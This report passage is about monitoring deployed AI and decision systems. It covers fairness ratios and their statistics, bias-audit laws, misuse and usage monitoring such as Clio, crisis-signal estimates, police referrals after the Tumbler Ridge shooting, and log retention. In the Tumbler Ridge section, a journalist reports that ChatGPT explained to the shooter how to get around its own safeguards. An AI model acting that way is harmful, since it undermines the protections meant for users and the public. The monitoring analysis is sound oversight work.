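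The lender can calculate the ratio every week, but the other two measures depend on repayments, which take a year to observe and are missing for refused applicants. Monitoring software has the same limits. According to DataRobot's *Set up fairness monitoring*, the product needs an identifier that links each prediction to its outcome before it can compare error rates.

### The four-fifths rule

The 0.8 limit comes from US employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Departments of Labor and Justice, and the Civil Service Commission adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, there is evidence of adverse impact if an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with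 the highest rate. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's bias-audit law, calls this test a rule of thumb that justifies further investigation.

A low ratio alone doesn't decide a court case, which follows a three-step test described in Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*. A worker first shows that a practice has an unequal effect. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with a less unequal effect.

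The federal government has withdrawn much of its support for this approach. Executive Order 14281 directs the EEOC to drop claims about unequal effects from its enforcement work (Seyfarth, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. The federal personnel office removed its references to the Guidelines, effective 31 July.

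The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The Guidelines remain in the federal regulations until a final rule takes effect.

Employers would still have reasons to calculate the ratio. The Justice Department's opinion can't repeal Title VII or bind the courts, and Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that liability for unequal effects will outlast the Guidelines. Some states are also tightening their rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect, according to Nelson Mullins' *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

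For the lender, the four-fifths rule is only a convention. Narla points out that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending, does not adopt it. The rule can also hide a large gap in refusal rates when approval rates are high. If a lender approves 95% of one group and 77% of another, the ratio is 0.81, which passes, even though the lender refuses 23% of the second group and only 5% of the first.

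### Small groups fail by chance

Suppose the lender offers a product for which it approves 20% of applicants, and that two groups have exactly the same true approval rate. The measured ratio will still vary from one sample to the next:

| Applicants in each group | Chance that a given group falls below 0.8 of the other |
|---:|---:|
| 30 | 32% |
| 100 | 21% |
| 300 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% |

With 100 applicants in each group, a given group fails the check about one time in five. The chance that at least one of the two groups fails is about twice as high. If the lender repeats the check every month on new applicants, a given group has a 94% chance of failing at least once in a year.

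Small samples can also hide real bias. If the true approval rates are 20% and 14%, the true ratio is 0.7, but with 100 applicants in each group the measured ratio will be 0.8 or higher about a third of the time. Chance failures are rarer when approval rates are higher. At the lender's usual 64%, a given group of 100 falls below 0.8 by chance only about one time in fifty.

Very small groups can badly distort a comparison. Narla tested models on data about criminal defendants. The test set of 1,235 people included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. One model's difference in error rates between groups was 1.000, the largest possible, but it fell to 0.296 when those eight people were excluded.

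Ignoring groups with fewer than about 30 members makes the figures steadier but leaves the people in them unprotected. The lender can instead combine several months of applications, so that a group with 25 applicants a month reaches 300 in a year. In the meantime, a loan officer could read every refusal in a group that small.

### Steadier alerts

One remedy is to calculate a confidence interval, a range of plausible values, for each bias measure in each period. Narla describes how Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recalculates bias measures on each scheduled window of live data and raises an alert when the interval falls outside an allowed range.

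Suppose the lender approves 20 of 100 applicants in one group and 14 of 100 in another. The ratio is 0.7, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 1.31. Because that range includes 0.8, there is no alert. With 200 and 140 approvals among 1,000 applicants each, the interval narrows to between 0.57 and 0.85, which still includes 0.8. At these approval rates, the lender would need about 2,200 applicants from each group for even a 50% chance of an alert. Using the interval greatly reduces false alarms, but a small lender could treat a group badly for years before getting an alert.

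DataRobot's product has two alert levels, "At Risk" and "Failing". The operator sets one fairness threshold, and the product counts how many protected characteristics, such as sex or age band, fall below it. This count determines the alert level, rather than separate cutoffs for the ratio, such as 0.9 and 0.8. The default limits are one for "At Risk" and two for "Failing". According to the documentation, the status changes when the count exceeds the limit, so a lender should test whether one failing characteristic is enough to trigger an alert.

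Counting failures shows how widespread a problem is but not how severe. A ratio of 0.79 counts as much as one of 0.30, so severe bias by sex alone might never reach "Failing". Counting also doesn't solve the problem of small groups, which can fail by luck. If a lender monitors five characteristics, and each independently has a 21% chance of failing by luck, at least one will fail in 69% of periods and at least two in 28%.

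Another approach is to add up small excesses over time with CUSUM (see "How alert thresholds are set"). Narla tested this in a study of fairness corrections. The study covered eight evaluations using seven independent sources of data on criminal justice, income, law students, consumer and agricultural lending, healthcare and education. The correction was ThresholdOptimizer, an open-source tool that gives each group its own decision threshold to reduce the difference between groups.

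The monitor started when the corrected model went live. In each period, it measured the gap in positive prediction rates between the most and least favoured groups and added any excess over 0.11 to a running total. It issued an alert when the total passed 0.1. A steady gap of 0.20 would trigger an alert in the second period, and a steady gap of 0.13 in the sixth.

Narla then simulated a decline in which each model lost 60% of its improvement. The results for 21 combinations of model and dataset fell into three groups:

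- Nine triggered alerts within two periods of going live, because the correction had never brought the gap below 0.1.
- Five had met that limit at first and triggered alerts seven or eight periods into the decline.
- Seven never triggered an alert. One of these had a gap that rose from 0.010 to about 0.13, but the simulation ended before enough excess had built up.

The nine early alerts are the most useful result, because an audit that only compared each model before and after correction would have counted some of these cases as successes. The test can't show how quickly the monitor would detect real bias, because Narla chose the size and shape of every decline.

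CUSUM also needs large enough groups. Suppose the lender compares six groups of 30 applicants, all with a true approval rate of 20%. The gap between the highest and lowest measured rates would average about 18 percentage points by chance alone. A monitor with Narla's settings would add to its running total in most periods and usually raise a false alarm within two or three periods.

An alert also should not trigger an automatic correction. In Narla's study, ThresholdOptimizer reduced the gap in nine of the 14 cases where it had been above 0.2, and in 13 of the 14 when Narla left out groups of fewer than 30 people. But ThresholdOptimizer increased the gap in three of the four cases where it had been below 0.05. In lending, giving applicants different thresholds by race or sex would usually itself be illegal discrimination.

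### When the operator doesn't know who belongs to which group

All of these comparisons require data on group membership, which many operators don't have. US rules generally stop lenders from asking about race or sex on consumer loans other than mortgages. Where lenders may ask, some applicants will decline to answer.

Missing answers can hide bias if people who don't state their group fare worse than those who do. Suppose a lender approves 64% of applicants in group A. Of 1,000 applicants in group B, 700 state their group and 60% of them are approved. The other 300 leave the question blank, and 30% of them are approved. Among people who answered, the ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's is 0.94. The true ratio is 0.80, because the lender approved only 51% of all group B applicants. The lender can't calculate the true ratio, but it can monitor the approval rate of everyone who left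 the question blank.

Some lenders use software to estimate group membership from surnames and addresses. Suppose the true approval rates are 64% for group A and 48% for group B, a ratio of 0.75. If 95% of the people the software places in group A belong there, compared with 70% of those it places in group B, the measured approval rates are 63.2% and 52.8%, a ratio of 0.84. These errors mix the two groups and make their approval rates look closer than they are, so an alert set to trigger below 0.8 does not trigger.

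If the lender knows how accurate the labels are, it can correct the measured gap for labelling errors. Dividing the measured gap of 10.4 points by 0.65 (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) gives the true gap of 16 points. This works only if the errors are unrelated to approval, and they may well be related. If the software recognises members of group B mostly in poor neighbourhoods, it will place the richer members in group A. The people it labels as group B then have worse finances than the group as a whole, and the measured gap can be too large.

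### The EU's new rules on sensitive data

EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion and health. The AI Act originally made an exception for bias checks only for providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. The European Parliament and Council explained that bias can also result from a deployer's actions or arise in systems outside the high-risk category. The retailer could therefore use the exception to check whether its assistant treats customers of different ethnic origins equally.

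The use of the data must be strictly necessary, and the operator must meet six conditions:

1. It can't do the check effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
2. It limits reuse of the data and applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
3. It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
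4. It doesn't pass the data to other parties or let them access it.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. It records why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Two of these conditions make monitoring awkward. A lender that wants an outside company to calculate its ratios may have to run the software itself, because that company must not access the data. The duty to delete the data suits a single investigation better than a check that runs for years. The lender could keep monthly totals of applications and approvals for each group and delete the individual records, as long as the groups are too large for anyone to be identified from the totals.

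The exception removes a legal reason for not checking for bias, which will help operators that already want to check. It doesn't oblige deployers, or providers of systems that are not high-risk, to do so. It also doesn't give a lender the right to make applicants answer questions about their background.

### Paired prompts for generated text

The retailer's assistant produces text, so there may be no approval rate to compare. The retailer can instead send it pairs of messages that are identical except for the group they name. For example, a customer asking about a late refund could mention being 25 years old in one message and 75 in the other. A consistent difference in the answers must then come from the age.

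Suppose the retailer sends 1,000 such pairs and checks whether the assistant offers a refund:

| Result for the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---:|
| Both customers get an offer | 880 |
| Neither gets an offer | 60 |
| Only the 25-year-old gets one | 42 |
| Only the 75-year-old gets one | 18 |

Some pairs would differ even without bias, but random differences should favour each age about equally. A split at least as uneven as 42 to 18 would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand. A four-fifths alert would miss this difference, because the assistant makes offers to 92.2% of the younger customers and 89.8% of the older ones, a selection-rate ratio of 0.97.

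To compare tone or helpfulness, the retailer needs people or an automated judge to grade the answers. It should first remove the age from both answers, or the judge's bias could affect the grades. If the retailer uses names to suggest ethnic origin, it needs many of them, because a single name may also suggest a customer's age or social class.

Paired prompts work well for daily test questions and for checks before each update. They need no personal data, since the retailer invents the customers. But few real customers state their age or ethnicity. The assistant may serve some of them worse because they write in a second language, use dialect or explain their problem differently. To detect that, the retailer has to compare the quality of real answers between groups, such as customers who write in different languages.

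### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam spent years trying to build a fair model for checking welfare applications, as described in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The model, Smart Check, gave each application a risk score, and the city investigated applicants with high scores for possible errors or fraud. A wrong flag therefore led to an intrusive inquiry into someone who had done nothing wrong.

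The city left sex, nationality and age out of Smart Check, which used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. Its developers also tried to avoid details that could stand in for the excluded ones, such as postcodes. Tests before launch still showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers changed the weight of different cases in the training data, and the difference shrank in further tests.

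The city then tried Smart Check on real applications, scoring almost 1,600 between April and July 2023. The bias reappeared in another direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often. It also flagged more people than the city had expected and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Amsterdam ended the project in November 2023.

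A monitor set to detect only bias against migrants would not have raised an alert during the pilot. An operator that has corrected a bias needs to set alert limits for bias in either direction and monitor other groups too, because correcting for nationality doesn't control bias against women.

Chance may have contributed to the reversal. If a model wrongly flags 10% of both men and women, and a pilot includes 800 of each, the measured rates will typically differ by about 1.5 percentage points and occasionally by more than three. A longer pilot would have reduced this uncertainty but exposed more people to wrong investigations. Since the model was no better than caseworkers, the city had little to gain by continuing.

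### New York City's bias-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to help choose candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. The audit compares selection rates across sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary that includes the selection-rate ratios and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

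The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 can still comply. The figure might, however, help a rejected candidate sue under another law. An annual audit also can't replace a monitor, because a tool that becomes biased a month after its audit can stay in use for another 11 months before the next audit.

Few employers published anything in the first months. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that replace human judgment or carry more weight than any other factor. Two companies using identical software could therefore have different duties, and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools.

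Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had good reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them or to keep their audits private. The published ratios are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

The city's enforcement was weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of its first two years, to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received only two complaints about these tools, according to Hoodline (2026). When the comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, 75% of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller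 was told to complain to the employer.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had made some effort to comply by publishing audits, and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the auditors' independence and the data they had used.

The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and one partly. It agreed to route complaints properly and review audits more thoroughly, but it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It cited limited resources and said it had seen no evidence of widespread violations. It was unlikely to see such evidence, because there had been only two complaints and the helpline misdirected most test calls.

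Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. The law firm expects more aggressive investigations and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

### What a passed ratio can hide

Critics of the selection-rate ratio object that a model can pass while treating people unfairly. If the lender approves the safest 64% of group A and a random 64% of group B, the ratio is 1, but the lender rejects many reliable borrowers in group B while approving less reliable ones. The ratio also ignores the terms of a loan, so it would stay at 1 if the lender charged everyone in group B more interest.

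In data from Lending Club, a US online lender, Narla found that one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest quarter, though their actual default rates differed by a factor of 1.4. A fairness correction brought the ratio of predictions to 0.97, close to parity, but the corrected model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level. The original model had predicted it for less than 4% of borrowers overall, and 20% actually defaulted. A lender that used the corrected model to refuse loans would have treated rich and poor about equally, but would have turned away many people who would have repaid. The correction also changed how the model balanced false alarms against missed defaults, so the fairness requirement may not be the only cause of the rise.

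The ratio still has advantages. It takes little effort to calculate and is available within days, long before anyone knows who repaid, so it can reveal a sudden fall in one group's approvals while there is still time to act. The Lending Club result would also have been obvious to anyone who looked at each group's rate as well as the ratio. These points strongly support using the ratio as an early warning, but they do little to justify New York's approach of making it the main result that employers have to publish.

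The Justice Department has the opposite worry, that such limits lead to unfair treatment. In its view, the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal results regardless of intent. An operator that approves more people from one group whenever the ratio is low would be open to the same criticism. The lender can avoid this by treating an alert as a reason to investigate. Loan officers would read a sample of refused applications from each group and look for faulty data or an input that predicts badly for one group, and the lender would change the model only if they found a fault.

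## Monitoring how the system is used

An accurate loan model can still do harm if someone uses it for a purpose it wasn't built for. Suppose a lender built its model for personal loans, and one branch starts using it for small-business applications. The scores look normal and arrive on time, so output monitors raise no alert. The lender can detect the problem only if it records who sent each request and for what kind of loan.

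Some misuse also can't be detected from a single answer. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel. Investigators started with some AI-generated social media posts and found a much larger operation, including a website of copied academic work and an index that flattered Russia. Most guardrails would not flag a request for a post about a research institute. Earlier in the year, OpenAI banned accounts whose owners posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026).

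### Volume, cost and purpose

The retailer's assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day at an average cost of 4p each, or £400 in total. One night, a script opens another 5,000 conversations and asks for a long essay in each, at 20p per conversation. The number of conversations rises by 50%, which could also happen during a sale, but the bill rises by 250%. The retailer should therefore monitor cost as well as the number of conversations, since cost shows the problem more clearly here.

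A daily limit on each account's conversations would have contained the damage. If 999 out of 1,000 customers have no more than 12 conversations a day, a limit of 20 affects almost nobody and keeps the cost of essays from one account to £4 a day. Someone with 100 accounts could still cost the retailer £400 a day, so it also needs alerts on total spending and on the number of new accounts. A hard cap on total spending is riskier because honest customers also lose the service once the script has used up the budget, so the cap should be far above the alert level.

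To monitor what the assistant is used for, the retailer lists the topics it has approved, such as orders, returns and product questions, and has a model assign each conversation to one of them or to "other". If "other" grows from 3% to 6% of conversations, someone should find out what the new ones are about. For example, customers who bought a heart-rate monitor may be asking what their readings mean, and the retailer never tested the assistant on medical questions. The retailer can then test and approve the new use, or send those customers elsewhere. The lender has an easier task because each request can include the loan type and the branch's name, so its software can reject any request marked as a business loan.

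### When loan officers overrule the model

The override rate is the share of recommendations that human reviewers reject. Suppose the lender's officers review 300 borderline applications a week, and before launch they disagreed with the model 12% of the time, which would be 36 overrides a week. If the underlying rate stays the same, the weekly count will vary by chance but will nearly always fall between 20 and 52. A count outside that range should trigger an alert.

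A fall to six overrides could mean that the model has improved or that officers have stopped checking its recommendations. To help tell which, the lender tracks how long officers spend on each case. A drop from six minutes to 40 seconds would suggest that they have stopped checking. The lender also mixes in 20 old applications with plainly wrong recommendations and counts how many the officers catch. Airport security agencies test their staff similarly by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags.

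If overrides rise to 75 a week, the model may have got worse, the lending policy may have changed, or one new officer may distrust the model. Tracking each officer's override rate would reveal the last cause. Under the 2011 guidance for US banks, which regulators have since replaced, a high override rate was a sign that a model may need rebuilding, as were overrides that consistently improved the results.

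Managers should not turn the normal override rate into a target, because an officer who has to overrule 12% of recommendations can do so by picking cases at random. Asking for a short reason with each override is more useful. If officers complain twenty times about the same faulty income field, an engineer can find it quickly.

### Tools that nobody approved

Staff may also use AI systems without their employer's knowledge. An officer who pastes an applicant's bank statement into a personal chatbot account bypasses every guardrail and monitor described in this report. Such use may be common. In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 57% of the employees said they hid their use of AI and presented its output as their own work.

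An employer can count visits to AI websites from its network, look for subscriptions in expense claims, and check which extensions staff have added to their browsers. These checks don't cover personal phones, and website visits don't show what someone typed. An anonymous survey can fill some of these gaps. Employers should also ask why people use unapproved tools, since a rise in their use often means that the approved tool is slow, weak or hard to access. If employers punish the first people who admit to unapproved use, staff will be less likely to answer the next survey honestly.

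### Summarising conversations without reading them

A fixed list of topics can't reveal a use that nobody thought of. Staff could find one by reading conversations, but that is slow and intrusive. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*, has a language model do most of the reading:

1. A model summarises each conversation in a sentence or two, for example "the user wants help with a late parcel", with instructions to leave out names and other private details.
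2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers, and groups them into clusters.
3. A model writes a title and description for each cluster, again without private details.
4. The system drops clusters that have too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify a person.
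5. A model arranges the clusters under broader headings, and analysts browse the result.

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated almost 20,000 artificial conversations in many languages, with known topics. Clio reconstructed the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy may be lower in use because real conversations change subject more than artificial ones do.

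The researchers then ran Clio on a million conversations with Claude. Web and mobile app development made up more than 10%, education more than 7%, and business strategy and operations almost 6%. Clio also found a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like a violation. In such cases, authorised staff can trace a cluster back to its accounts, so privacy depends on access rules as well as the software.

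Comparing Clio's results with those of Anthropic's existing classifiers showed that the classifiers had missed some harmful translation requests. They had also wrongly flagged job seekers who pasted in their own CVs and players who discussed combat in fantasy games.

The minimum cluster size determines what analysts can see. If the retailer requires 50 different customers in a cluster, a problem that affects 30 never appears under its own title. With a minimum of five, it might appear, but describing a group as small as five could reveal who is in it. If the minimum counts accounts instead of people, one person with many accounts can meet it alone.

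In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used software to label messages by purpose, so no researcher had to read them. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to more than 70% in June 2025, the kind of shift a purpose monitor should detect. *Urania* (2025), by researchers at Google, adds random noise so that including or leaving out any one person's conversation barely changes the published result. This technique, called differential privacy, gives a mathematical guarantee, whereas Clio relies on models following instructions. The noise makes small clusters of conversations the hardest to report.

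### Rare signals among hundreds of millions of users

Some of the most serious signals are too rare to stand out in a list of topics, so an operator has to search for them deliberately. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but that for a long time the company did not look for signs of distress in ChatGPT conversations. The article also describes troubling findings about heavy users from a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Safety researchers suggested reminding people in very long sessions to take a break, but some colleagues thought the study too small and loosely designed. The idea lapsed until months later, after reports of severe harm to some users. An operator can easily measure session length without reading the conversation.

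In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated how many users showed signs of a crisis in a given week. The company had recently reported that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
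| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These are rough estimates, and OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change them greatly. If a detector caught everyone with signs of psychosis but also wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, a true share of 0.02% would appear as 0.07%. The figures also can't show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because people already in crisis may turn to it for help.

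Estimating such a small share precisely also takes a lot of data. Getting within a tenth of the true value takes a random sample of about 550,000 users for a share of 0.07%, compared with about 7,300 for a share of 5%. OpenAI has enough users for this, but the retailer doesn't. Even if its customers showed such signs as often as ChatGPT's users, that would be about 35 of its 50,000 weekly customers, and the number could easily be 25 or 45 by chance. A business of that size is better off with a guardrail that offers help in each conversation than with a chart of the weekly rate.

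### The Tumbler Ridge account

Monitoring may flag a user whose activity needs to be reported outside the company. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT account that appeared to break the company's rules on violence. Human reviewers examined the account, and the company banned it. The reviewers also considered reporting it to the police but found no "credible and imminent planning", according to a letter to Canada's AI minister from O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy.

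In February 2026 the account's owner, an 18-year-old, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to police cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Canadian authorities after the attack.

O'Leary wrote that the company had already made its criteria more flexible in the preceding months, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers could now refer a case even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under these criteria, OpenAI would have referred the June account. O'Leary did not mention anyone rechecking accounts the company had already banned. An operator that loosens a referral rule can apply the new rule to stored cases, which here might have identified the account before the shooting.

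The shooter had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. OpenAI promised to improve that system, to review the thresholds of its automated detectors periodically, and to set up direct contacts with Canadian police.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) sets out the current procedure. Automated systems flag an account or conversation. Trained reviewers read it in context, including the user's earlier behaviour, and dismiss the flag, ban the account or escalate the case. Investigators assess escalated cases against structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The wording is close to the June 2025 standard, but OpenAI has changed how much a user has to reveal before reviewers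 can conclude that the risk is imminent.

In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). That month an American journalist published some of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT and reported that it had explained how to get around its own safeguards. The Canadian government said the report raised "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

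### Should companies call the police sooner?

Supporters of a lower threshold can argue that missing an attack that could kill people is worse than sending police on an unpleasant, unnecessary visit. In a case like this one, reviewers have already read the conversation, so a referral requires no further reading. Police may also know about earlier threats or access to guns that the company doesn't, and a weak warning sign from a chatbot could matter a lot alongside that information. A ban alone does little to stop the person, who can open another account or switch to another company's chatbot.

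OpenAI's own argument for limiting referrals to the police is privacy. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company wanted to avoid the unintended consequences of overly broad referrals (reported in CGTN, 2026). People write fiction, vent anger and seek help with violent thoughts, and some would stop if they expected a police visit. Since real attackers are rare, even careful reviewers would mostly report people who were never going to hurt anyone (see "Guardrails that check each request and answer"). A visit by armed police can itself be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. ChatGPT also has users in countries where a report to the police may expose a person to serious abuse.

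One arrest shows how hard it is to judge the results of referring users to law enforcement. In Florida, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described where he would wait for her and the guns he had bought. OpenAI told the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to a Korean news report (Park, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). His lawyer said he owned no guns. The referral may well have saved a life, but the man had named a target, a method and a deadline, so the case is little evidence for referring users at a lower threshold.

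*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a second case, from Brazil. OpenAI passed on the conversations of a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and the authorities held him for 54 days. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Whether or not he is guilty, a company that refers a user to law enforcement should provide enough context for investigators to judge whether the user was planning a crime or writing fiction.

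OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. That is about one for every four million of its 800 million weekly users, so the threshold remains very high. Rijo points out that the company gave no earlier figure and did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including those numbers.

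Without them, nobody outside the company can tell whether the threshold is right. The Tumbler Ridge case is known because of how it ended, so it would also help to know how many people OpenAI banned for violent content under the old criteria without a referral, and how many of them later harmed someone. If one in several thousand did, a much lower threshold would send the police to thousands of homes for each attacker they found. On present evidence, the flexible criteria are easy to defend because they let trained reviewers act on a serious case that lacks one detail, but a rule that every ban for violence must be referred to the police is not easy to defend.

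Companies can also act without calling the police. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat in which someone fixates on seriously harming another person, and that accounts could be temporarily paused after repeated cases. Since July, it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). These steps harm a wrongly flagged user much less than a police inquiry would, so their thresholds can be lower. Under any referral rule, detecting returning users better would have helped with the second account.

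### What to log, and for how long

All these monitors depend on records of what people did, and in many places the law limits how long an organisation may keep them. The EU's general data protection law allows an organisation to keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires, with no fixed period, so the organisation has to state a purpose for each kind of record. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the system-generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. The article starts to apply to lenders in December 2027. In the United States, rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally require lenders to keep consumer applications for 25 months after telling applicants the decision.

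The lender needs its records for longer than six months in any case, since it takes a year to learn who defaulted. The retailer has more choice, and could set different periods for different records:

| Record | Retention period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Text of ordinary conversations | 90 days | Grading samples and tracing faults |
| Text of disputed or flagged conversations | Until the case closes | Refunds and appeals |
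| Topic, cost and actions, with a code instead of a name | 13 months | Comparison with the same month last year |
| Monthly totals | No limit | Long-term trends |

Thirty days would be too short a time to keep the text. Anthropic took 30 days to deploy a first fix for the bug that sent requests to the wrong servers, so a company that deleted text after 30 days would have been losing the earliest evidence just as it found the cause. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk to customers but doesn't remove it, because an order for an unusual product on a known date may be enough to identify someone. Sidhu and colleagues note that logging raises privacy concerns even when organisations use codes or totals.

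Customers should know if people may read their conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported, based on leaked documents, that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information. The EU's top court ruled in 2025 that the company that collects the data is responsible for informing people (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). So if the retailer hires a firm to grade its assistant's answers, it can't leave it to that firm to tell customers. The loan officers should also be told that their override rates and working times are tracked, because these are personal data too.

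Authorities can also obtain stored conversations by requesting them. OpenAI (2025) requires valid legal process, such as a subpoena or search warrant, before it hands over data, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' accounts and disclosed data in response to 62 of them. It received 146 such requests in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. A company can't hand over conversations it has already deleted, which is a reason to delete on schedule. Once a valid demand arrives, however, the company generally has to keep the relevant records.

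## Turning alerts into action

Before launch, an organisation has to agree how serious each alert is, who receives it, how soon that person must respond, what they may do without asking permission, and who can switch the system off. These practices are most established for service health, which covers response time, errors and the cost of each request.

### Error budgets

Engineers set a target for the share of requests that must succeed. The error budget is the number of failures the target allows. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives the example of a service with a 99.9% target that receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks, so its error budget is 1,000 failures. A very slow answer can also count as a failure.

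Suppose the retailer's assistant handles 1.5 million requests in 30 days. With a 99.9% target, its budget is 1,500 failures, and a steady failure rate of 0.1% would use it up exactly at the end of the month. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide to setting alerts on such targets, recommends alerts based on how many times faster than this the service is spending its budget:

| Spending rate | Share of requests failing | Lasting for | Failures | Budget used | Response |
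|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|---|
| 14.4 times | 1.44% | 1 hour | 30 | 2% | Page |
| 6 times | 0.6% | 6 hours | 75 | 5% | Page |
| 1 times | 0.1% | 3 days | 150 | 10% | Ticket |

The budget used is the spending rate multiplied by the window's share of the month. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so the top row uses 14.4 × 1/720, or 2%, of the budget. At that rate the whole budget would be gone in about two days, which justifies a page, a message that calls the engineer on duty at any hour. A ticket can wait for the next working day.

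An hourly average can stay high for up to an hour after a fault ends. Google therefore adds a second averaging window, a twelfth as long, and raises the alert only while both averages are above the limit. An alert based on a one-hour window then stops about five minutes after the failures do.

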